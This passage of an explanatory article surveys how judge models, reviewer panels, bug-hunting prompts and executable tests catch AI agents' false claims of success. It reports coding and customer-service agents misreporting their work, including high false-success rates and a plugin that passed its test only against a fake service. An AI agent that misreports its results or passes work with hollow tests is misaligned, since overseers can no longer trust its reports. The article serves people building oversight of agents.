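Another model also makes its own mistakes. About 9% of the false reports from GPT and Gemini seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge. In these cases, the models most often claimed that a feature or tool Claude had used didn't exist. An agent that acted on such a report would remove working code.

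A panel of judges can reduce the influence of any one model. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different model families on the IFEval instructions, which lowered self-preference but didn't remove it. The judges' quality contributed more to the improvement than their variety did. A panel of five requires five judgments of every piece of work.

Stricter instructions have a smaller effect but cost less. Reviewers told to look for bugs in the SWE-bench Pro patches gave high estimates to 45% of the failures, down from 72%. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change meant to add a field to a library catalogue an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and put the chance at 25%. The cost per patch rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

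With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the bug hunt lowered the estimates by about the same amount for good and bad patches (11 and 12 points), so it didn't make the reviewer better at finding failures. A simple correction to the original estimates would have been more accurate. With Gemini and Opus, the estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, though the differences could be due to chance. Developers who try a harsher prompt should therefore check how many good patches it rejects as well as how many bad ones it catches.

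A fresh judge can also catch agents' false claims of success. In *RUIBench*, the judge saw only the final camera images, and it recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had already received the same images, so missing information can't explain most of their errors. But these rates mean little without the share of true claims the judge rejects, because a judge that rejected everything would catch every false claim.

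*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found a false success rate of 3% in simulated customer-service tasks where an independent process could verify the agent's actions, and 44% to 52% in tasks where only the agent had control. These were different kinds of task, so other differences may have contributed to the gap. The paper also warns that language-model judges can take a long, complex series of actions as a sign of success, even if the agent only read information and changed nothing.

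An executable test avoids that problem because its result doesn't depend on how convincing the work looks. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) describes a standard from the benchmark SWT-Bench that requires a test to fail on the faulty code and pass on the developer's fix. In the SWT-Bench experiments, accepting only patches that passed such tests meant that a substantially larger share of the accepted patches was correct. An agent at work doesn't have the developer's fix, so it can check only that the test fails on the faulty code.

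That half would still help the shop, because a refund test would keep failing until the agent changed the refund code. But a test that uses a fake version of the provider might pass anyway. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes one such case, where a rebuilt plugin passed its start-up test in 19 milliseconds with a fake version of the service it was meant to use.
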